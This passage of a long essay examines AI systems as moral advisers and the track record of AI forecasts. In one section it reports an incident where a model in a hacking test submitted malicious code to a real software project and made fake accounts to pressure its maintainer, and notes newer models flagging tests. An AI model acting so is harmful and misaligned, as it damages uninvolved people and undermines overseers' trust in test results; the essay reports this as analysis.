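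Allen conceded a good deal. He quoted a passage from his essay before it was edited, which suggested that ethical theories may be mainly useful for pointing out ways to evaluate an action afterwards, such as how it affected people's welfare or whether it treated them with respect. People don't need to think of these theories when they act. He wanted to keep "maximise overall well-being" as a rule of thumb, because something that mattered in one case might matter in the next. He agreed that no higher principle decides between rules of thumb when they conflict.

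Allen at first thought Dancy opposed any attempt to build machines with subtle judgement. After Dancy corrected him, they disagreed about little except how useful rules of thumb are.

If Dancy is right, moral machines are much harder to build by writing down rules, but no harder by training a network on examples. But the finished machine is harder to check. If principles settled moral questions, an auditor could work out the right answer and compare it with the machine's. Without such principles, the auditor has to rely on the verdicts of people with good judgement, and people disagree about who those are. Most of the evidence about AI moral advice consists of people's opinions of it.

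### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which has no connection to Colin Allen, tried training on examples on a large scale. In October 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues put Delphi online, a neural network trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, mostly about everyday life. A user typed in a situation and got back a short verdict, such as "it's wrong". In the researchers' tests, human raters accepted up to 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time.

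Delphi handled some of the slight changes that interested Dancy. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save your child was okay, and killing a bear to please your child was wrong. It failed badly on others. According to *The New York Times*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and Delphi answered that he should. When he changed the number to 101, it answered that he should not. Other users got it to approve of genocide by adding that this would make everybody happy. Delphi could score 92.1% and still fail in these ways because the score counts every mistake equally and depends on which situations are in the test.

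Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole approach. A network trained on what a group of people consider right can at best predict what such people would say, but Delphi presented its predictions as moral verdicts. The majority can be wrong, as it was about slavery in many times and places. Delphi is also an odd sort of counsellor, because its makers warned on its website that nobody should use its output as advice.

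### How good the advice looks

General chatbots soon made Delphi look primitive because they give reasons for their moral judgments. Colin Allen and others had long before proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral statements from a person's. A machine might fail this test because its answers are morally better than a person's, so they also proposed a comparative version, which the machine passes if judges consider its answers at least as moral as the person's.

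Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten actions was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each. The actions included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and kept its first answers. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers. They weren't told that a computer had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had.

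GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The participants rated its answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy, and agreed with them more often, but saw no clear difference in compassion. The preference was widespread but not huge. The typical participant's agreement score was equivalent to siding with GPT-4 in six pairs and with the student in four. When Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of the participants identified it correctly more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

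This is a fairly easy test, because the human answers came from undergraduates and it covers armed robbery, which few people need advice about. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer on average.

In work published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues chose a stronger human comparison, testing advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against that of Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah is a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Scientific American reported that the study's 900 evaluators rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. However, the model may have seen some of the columns in training, since they were published before its training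 data ended.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4 was released. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. They also recruited judges who might notice subtle mistakes: 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, as well as 100 people from an online platform. None of the judges knew who had written what.

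Judges who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Judges who chose between the two preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The figure was 59.6% for the online participants, 51.3% for the students and 55.5% for the experts. Only 11 experts made this comparison, and the margin of error on their figure runs from about a third to three quarters. The experts did not clearly prefer Appiah's advice, but the result can't show that they thought GPT-4's was as good.

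Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 other people about the same dilemmas. Of those who had seen no advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI. The others read both replies and said which was more useful. Appiah's was chosen by 53.2% of those who were told who wrote each reply and 46.3% of those who weren't. Someone might find the machine's text more useful and still want to talk to a person, so the lower figures don't show that reading the advice overcame people's distrust. The two groups that read the advice answered the same question, and naming the writers raised the share who chose Appiah's reply by about seven percentage points.

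Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also found that participants agreed less with a moral judgement if they thought an AI had made it, whether or not one had. In the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, participants tended to prefer the reasons given by one of the two models, but often believed that the reasons they preferred came from a human. Both models were versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022 and are now very old.

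None of these experiments used a model current in late 2026. Newer models probably write at least as persuasively, so the results are still relevant to whether people will find machine advice convincing. But the experiments measured how good the advice seemed to people reading about a stranger's problem, and nobody followed the advice and reported how it turned out.

### Advice that changes with the wording

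An adviser whose recommendation depends on how someone happens to phrase the question is unreliable whichever moral theory is true. Consistency was one of the qualities Giubilini and Savulescu required of their adviser, and people can test for it without agreeing on the right answer.

The first chatbots did poorly. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed people a trolley problem with one of six of these answers. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

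The answers influenced people so much that, in the version where someone has to push a stranger off a bridge, the majority verdict depended on which answer they had read. Knowing that a chatbot had written it made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without any advice. As planned in advance, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. These participants had presumably paid the most attention, so the effect on everyone else may have been smaller.

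Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for patterns in the inconsistency. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all from 2023 and 2024. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), describes comparisons with groups of 285, 474 and 491 people. Some of the dilemmas were about breaking a rule to save more lives, a problem long used in moral psychology. Others were adapted from Reddit posts in which people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly.

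The models were biased towards doing nothing, more strongly than people are. One question concerned a person who hates his job, though it helps many people. Human participants chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before.

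The models were also biased towards the word "no". Suppose someone is in an important meeting and his roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether he should leave to help, and "no" again when asked whether he should stay instead of helping. Rewording the Reddit questions in this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. If so, training intended to make the models well behaved made them worse advisers in this respect.

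Matching popular opinion is different from being consistent. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 940 people rated 60 situations and that two ChatGPT models, one of them GPT-4o, predicted the ratings. The predictions put the situations in roughly the right order but differed clearly from the ratings in 52 of the 60. The models tended to predict higher ratings than people gave for good and neutral actions, and lower ratings for bad ones. This is a serious fault in a program meant to report what people think, but much less so in an adviser, who may have good reason to disagree with the public.

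Garcia and colleagues found that their two models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) found that two chatbots' answers to 12 moral scenarios varied with the context. These findings count against another common expectation, that machines will be coldly utilitarian. Worries about inconsistency have better support, though the evidence for them is also old. The rewording tests would be easy to repeat on the models of late 2026, and anyone who recommends those models as counsellors should want to see the results.

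### Does a machine have the standing to advise?

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) uses a story to argue that even perfectly consistent advice might be worth little if it comes from a machine. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors stop treatment, his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in reduced health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, though he often put his family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts with astounding accuracy, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily.

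Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's word about his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. Sparrow explains the difference roughly as follows:

1. A moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. Adam can't hand it over, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about what he did.
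2. The weight of moral advice depends on who gives it, including how that person has lived and how seriously they speak.
3. A machine has no life of the relevant sort, and no face or body with which to show that it means what it says.
4. So a machine has no moral authority, and its advice can have at most the value of advice in a book.

Words that are profound when a moral exemplar speaks them, he writes, are banal on a tea towel.

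The story is somewhat loaded, because part of what is wrong is how Adam uses the advice. He would be just as shallow if he telephoned the panel of experts and did whatever they said. The first premise seems true, but it applies equally to advice from people. Sparrow agrees that asking others for advice can be right, and that the person who asks remains responsible. His case against machines therefore depends on the second and third premises.

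Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed, time is running out, and he has considered tossing a coin. He realises that nobody knew his father better than he did, and that nobody knows him better than Hal. Hal offers to help, and Adam accepts, aware that there is no perfect answer and that the responsibility is his. Gogoshin thinks that most of us would not criticise this Adam. Someone might also read the message on the tea towel, think it over and decide to live by it, without knowing anything about who printed it.

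Sparrow and Gogoshin can both be right about the machines they describe, because those machines do different jobs. Sparrow's app tells Adam what is right, whereas Hal applies Adam's own values, which requires information about Adam but not a moral life of its own. Hal must also distinguish what Adam values from what he habitually does. If Adam always avoids painful decisions, an accurate prediction that he will avoid this one doesn't help him. Gogoshin also says that a good adviser should point out considerations the other person has missed, which may require values that Hal doesn't have.

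The tea towel example seems to me to favour Gogoshin, at least where the advice consists of reasons, because a good reason is no worse if nobody vouches for it.

Readers in the blind experiments saw only the text, and they found much of value in it. Sparrow could answer that none of those readers had a father in intensive care. People who do face such a decision may want to hear from someone who has been through it, and a machine can't offer that.

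Better technology would not remove Sparrow's objection, which applies even to a machine whose words are identical to a wise person's. He doubts that a machine could ever have the kind of life that would change his mind, and suspects that if one did, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

### Moral talk and moral conduct

Part of a person's moral standing comes from living by the values they recommend. Gogoshin thought Hal might even qualify as a moral agent if it followed its own advice. Gogoshin also thought machines were more likely to do this than "creatures of flesh and blood", but an incident in 2026 suggests otherwise.

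For a routine test of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

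AISI replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. But telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

Pointing out the real victim did not help, which makes it less likely that the model simply failed to notice the moral problem while busy with a task, as models that know what a car wash is for still recommend walking there. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their conduct would improve outside a test. The filters were also off, and the attack rate is weak evidence of how often a model would attack in ordinary use.

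A model's good answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence about how it will act. Bad conduct also doesn't make its advice wrong. Sparrow himself notes there is little evidence that people who teach ethics behave better than anyone else. The gap between advice and conduct matters less for a program that only talks than for one that can also send its user's emails and spend her money. Moor's explicit ethical agents have to act well, but a counsellor can leave the acting to someone else.

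### Which counsellors have arrived

Machines that supply morally relevant facts already exist. The woman with the ailing father can ask a chatbot about care homes and falls, and check the answers that matter most.

Machines that apply a user's values also exist, since a user can tell a chatbot what she cares about and ask which option fits. It is less certain whether any of them meets Giubilini and Savulescu's specification. Researchers are still building prototypes, such as the one in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026), which combines several language models. A reasonable test would be to give a system the same values and facts in many wordings and see whether its recommendation stayed the same. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested would probably have failed this test.

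A chatbot will also question its user if she asks. None of the experiments described here has shown that people judge better afterwards. Krügel and colleagues found that advice changed people's judgements without their noticing, which is the opposite of what a good questioner tries to do. Researchers could compare people who had talked to a questioning chatbot with people who had thought alone for the same length of time, and see whose judgements held up better when the same dilemma was reworded.

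Machine counsellors have existed at least since MedEthEx, if the term covers any program that tells people what is right. A stricter definition also requires that people would do better to follow the program's verdicts than to trust their own judgement, and nobody has shown that any machine meets it. High ratings from readers don't show this. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot for moral advice. Those who found chatbots more likeable also tended to consider them more moral. The survey can't show which belief caused the other, but likeability is a poor reason to trust a moral verdict.

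## Forecasts, prophecies and their record

Plenty of people expect that machines will soon give moral verdicts worth following. "Wise machines are coming soon" is a prophecy, a prediction that lacks a defined event, a date or probability, or a way to check it. A forecast has all of these. Here is one attempt to turn the prophecy into a forecast:

> There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2030 a company will sell an AI system that passes this test. A hundred people facing a serious moral decision consult the system, and a hundred others consult an experienced human counsellor. A year later, interviewers who don't know which adviser each person had ask whether they stand by their decision. The system passes if at least as many people stand by their decision in its group as in the counsellor's.

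The original sentence specifies none of this. Someone who believes it could also reject the test, because people sometimes stand by terrible decisions and regret good ones. Any test has to replace "wise" with something an interviewer can record, and that choice greatly affects the result. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, readers who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's advice to a newspaper columnist's, so by that test the event has already happened, but by a stricter one it may never happen.

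One outcome can't refute a forecast of 60%, so checking a forecaster takes many forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Four predictions from 1958

In 1958, Herbert Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell published four predictions of what would happen within ten years, including that a computer would become chess champion. They set a clear deadline but did not clearly define some of the events.

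**A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.** This forecast was the easiest to check. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline.

**A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.** When this came true depends on what counts as important and how much of the work the computer has to do. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, but they had devised the proof themselves. In 1996 a program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that few people outside the field had heard of.

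The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859, is clearly important enough. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with AI, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. One could still object that Riemann, not a computer, came up with the statement. Apart from that, the prediction came true 28 years late if the Robbins conjecture is important enough, and 58 years late if it isn't.

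Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. A computer at the University of Illinois had already composed a string quartet by 1957, so the open question was whether critics would accept such music, and Simon and Newell didn't say which critics or how many. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, a professor's imitation and one by David Cope's composing program, and took the program's piece for the real Bach. That is impressive, but the listeners were not critics and the program had Bach's own music to work from.

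One prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Psychologists began to describe memory and attention in terms of storing and processing information, but most of their theories still consist of ordinary prose and statistics. The prediction therefore seems to have failed, although some of these theories could arguably count as "qualitative statements" about programs.

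In the same article, Simon and Newell also prophesied that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They were nowhere near it in 1985, and in 2026 they still can't reliably do household work such as laundry.

Simon was badly wrong about timing, but others were also wrong to take the failures of the 1960s as evidence about what computers could ever do. Dreyfus, for example, made a good criticism of Simon's timeline but turned it into a bad prediction of his own.

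Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec came later and allowed more time. Wallach (2010) gives a range of 2020 to 2050 for their predictions of human-level computers, which ends 24 years from now. Kurzweil also made a proper forecast in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, under written rules, that a computer would pass a strict version of Turing's test by 2029. Moravec wrote in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

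Wallach complained that "it isn't enough to project" human-level AI, and that someone has to explain how to get there. This was a fair criticism of an argument from Moore's law. But much of AI's improvement turned out to come from growth in computing power, and Kurzweil's date looks far more plausible now than it did in 2010, though it is harder to say the same of Moravec's robots.

### Predictions of slowness

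Colin Allen also made a prophecy in 2011 when he remarked that machines capable of following moral principles seemed as far in the future as the coining of the word "robot" was in the past. The word was then 91 years old, which would put such machines in 2102, though he surely didn't mean the date exactly. By 2022 Anthropic was training chatbots on a written list of principles, and current models can apply a principle to a new case and explain how. If that counts as following a principle, it took about a decade. But the attack on a real software project during AISI's test suggests that models don't yet act on principles reliably, and that Allen hasn't been refuted if following a principle requires this. Allen also expected that making AI "friendly" would take considerable scientific progress on several fronts, and this has held up well.

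A bolder forecast, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe as a frequent argument, is that superintelligent machines are hundreds, if not thousands, of years away. Events could refute it next year, but nobody alive today will see it confirmed, so the people who make it can't build a record of success.

Some recent predictions of slow progress included numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and others. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's predictions for a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change every few months, so scores on later sets could be lower, but the experts' date for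 reaching 33% seems to have been about five years too late.

The panel also considered whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An American foundation offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in 2025 put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. If the November proof counts as a solution, an expert who said 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one who said 30% gets 0.49. One question is weak evidence of skill, and a 30% forecast didn't rule out a solution, but these were specialists forecasting over fifteen years, and the proof came after about one.

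### Armstrong and Sotala

The best-known study of old AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It draws on 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still to come. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives, and found no support for it.

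Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, showed that this came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had used a column that seemed to mark who was an expert, but it recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, for example by relying on expert authority or by using a model. So the study had never compared experts with non-experts, and it leaves open whether experts predict any better.

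One unflattering explanation for the clustering around twenty years is that forecasters choose a date close enough to be exciting but too far away to embarrass them. The cluster may also partly reflect who makes predictions, since the collection includes only people who chose to publish a date, and someone who expected AI in three hundred years had little reason to write about it.

### Asking the researchers

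Surveys reduce this problem by putting the same questions to everyone in a defined group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in a leading journal. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour. The table shows the years by which each had a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

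| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and a series of much better models came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey invited researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but the new groups answered much like the old ones, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

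The two columns can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but the researchers expected the second to come 69 years after the first. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much a job involves.

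Even the form of the question affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance of success within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point for every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* mentions a far more extreme case from an earlier survey by the same institute. Respondents who answered in percentages gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5%. When they had to give odds in the form "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two answers are inconsistent, and many respondents probably had no definite belief before the survey.

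Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys argues that this didn't distort the results much, since the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. The *FAQ* still advises treating the answers as rough estimates, which seems right given events so far. The researchers thought AI would probably be able to fold laundry within ten years, but that solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the few tasks that would probably take longer. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, before it could fold laundry.

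The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026. It used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for the software tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public, and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

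These dates are surprisingly late. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. According to the online post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons originally doubled every seven months, but those of models from 2024 onwards doubled about every three and a half months. The slower trend would reach eight hours around September 2027 and the faster one around the end of 2026. The experts' own forecast for the end of 2026, 3.4 hours, implies a doubling roughly every seven months until then. So they either expected progress to slow sharply afterwards or, more likely, hadn't compared their two answers. By December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" may not mean 80% of the time.

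### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important new evidence about timelines concerns AI's contribution to AI research. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become much faster than past trends suggest. In spring 2026 it was still hard to tell whether anything like this had begun. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But this needn't mean that any company's growth was speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

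In November METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. METR staff examined the company's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

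Lorica (2026) sets out the limits of the finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which moral advice, for example, rarely has. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

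The finding surprised many people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) Their reaction surprised Mowshowitz, but the finding did not, because the companies had been saying much the same for months.

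Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it implies that AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) goes roughly as follows:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each normally accounts for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before. To double the total, algorithms must then improve three times as fast, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
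2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computer time for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work. Speeding it up two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. The easy ideas go first, so researchers need ever more help just to keep up the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times.

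Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at estimating the benefit.

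Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Benjamin Todd, who had been cautious in the spring, extrapolated Anthropic's data after METR's report and found that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

Other current forecasts are less dramatic but still early. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who chose to enter its forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for machines that beat people at every cognitive task. These forecasters had done well on the previous year's questions. They were about right on benchmark scores, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*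 also found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This record is a good reason to trust such forecasters about next year's benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to trust their date for general AI, because no forecast of that kind has yet come true.

### The case for longer timelines

METR measured speed, but the arrival date of general AI also depends on how much work remains. Doubling the old pace would cut a wait of twenty years to ten, or sixty to thirty, and we can't determine from benchmarks which estimate is right. Benchmarks measure tasks that people have managed to specify and score, and the remaining work may consist largely of things they haven't. Continual learning, reliability over long periods and manual dexterity are the obvious candidates.

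The pace might also fall again. Cotra's third step applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones, and ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Experiments need chips and electricity, and companies can't add those as quickly as they can copy a program. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but a year is a short time, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

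Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written on the economics of AI, argued in 2025 that general AI was probably still decades away. He held that good scores on self-contained problems are a poor guide to whether a machine could replace someone at work, because jobs require many abilities that tests leave out. Since then the scores have risen faster than almost anyone expected, and AI has taken over most of the coding at the leading laboratories. This weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because programming is unusually easy for a machine to practise and check. If AI systems were running whole departments in ordinary companies by 2028 with little supervision, his view would be very hard to maintain. Erdil would look right if they were still confined mostly to software and mathematics in 2032.

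### Why informed people still disagree

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI treated its ARC-AGI-3 score as the arrival of general AI. Someone who thinks general AI must be able to do every occupation, including plumbing, can accept everything OpenAI reported and still expect to wait decades. They may not disagree about any facts, and could find out by agreeing on a test.

Others disagree because they have seen different evidence or give it different weight. People inside the laboratories have used models that the public hasn't. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had barely accelerated, apart from one jump. Even people with the same evidence have to decide how much weight to give benchmarks relative to such things as slow changes in the wider economy or a long history of disappointed hopes. Davidson tried to quantify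 that history with a prior.

Interests also influence predictions, and they can pull in different directions. A company that is selling shares, as Anthropic was in November, gains if investors believe its technology is about to transform the world. But Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which gave the company a reason to delay saying that it had reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold in July. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. Critics of AI and forecasters who have published a date also have careers and reputations at stake. These interests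 don't make a prediction false, but they are a reason to give more weight to findings that the people reporting them didn't expect or want, a description that METR's finding partly fits.

### How far to trust a date

The record gives good reason to distrust confident dates, whether early or late. Simon's confident published forecast for 1985 was too early, while experts in the 2020s expected programming scores to take five years to reach levels they reached in a few months. In both cases, well-informed people extrapolated from the experience of their own time.

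Correcting for this by always expecting things sooner, or always later, would be a mistake. For decades the predictors who attracted most attention were too optimistic. In the last few years, forecasts about mathematics and programming have mostly been too slow, while progress in robotics has been much less encouraging. Anyone who relied only on the record of the 1960s would have been badly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. Relying only on the record of 2026 may lead to an equally bad error about when robots will be able to do laundry.

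Short-term forecasts of well-defined scores have done reasonably well, and there is no reason to treat them like prophecies. The evidence now makes it a serious possibility that general AI will arrive within a few years, which the surveys of 2016 and 2022 gave little reason to expect. The evidence doesn't justify certainty about whether general AI will exist by 2030.

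## Discussing moral machines without giving a date

Predicted dates for general AI have been so unreliable that many people who write about moral machines leave them out. Some suppose that such a machine exists and ask what would follow, while others discuss only machines already in use. Their reasons differ and support different kinds of conclusions.

### Reasons for leaving the date out

In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), LaChat calls an AI that would count as a person "theoretically possible, albeit perhaps practically improbable". He worked at a Methodist theological school in Ohio and had taught a course on minds, machines and morals with a mathematician. Most of their students rejected the idea outright at first, but later doubted only that anyone would manage something so complicated. LaChat came to think that imagining an artificial person was a good way to teach ethics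 because it gives people some distance from themselves, and he wrote that little of the effort would be lost if no machine ever passed Turing's test.

One of LaChat's examples is Asimov's third law, which puts a robot's own survival last. A robot that follows it must sacrifice itself whenever that would save someone. We don't demand this of people. We call a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades a hero, but we don't blame one who doesn't. LaChat asks whether it would be bad to wire self-sacrifice into robots, and points out how similar this is to asking how we should bring up our children, a comparison that is just as useful if such a robot is impossible.

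LaChat also had a more urgent reason, which was that making a person means experimenting on that person. The subject can't benefit as a sick patient might, because it doesn't exist until the experiment succeeds, and codes of medical ethics are very strict about such experiments. He concluded that making an artificial person would be wrong on the face of it, though perhaps acceptable if its makers could guarantee it a decent start in life, which they would have to think about beforehand. Unlike his point about teaching, this one matters only if somebody might succeed in making such a person.

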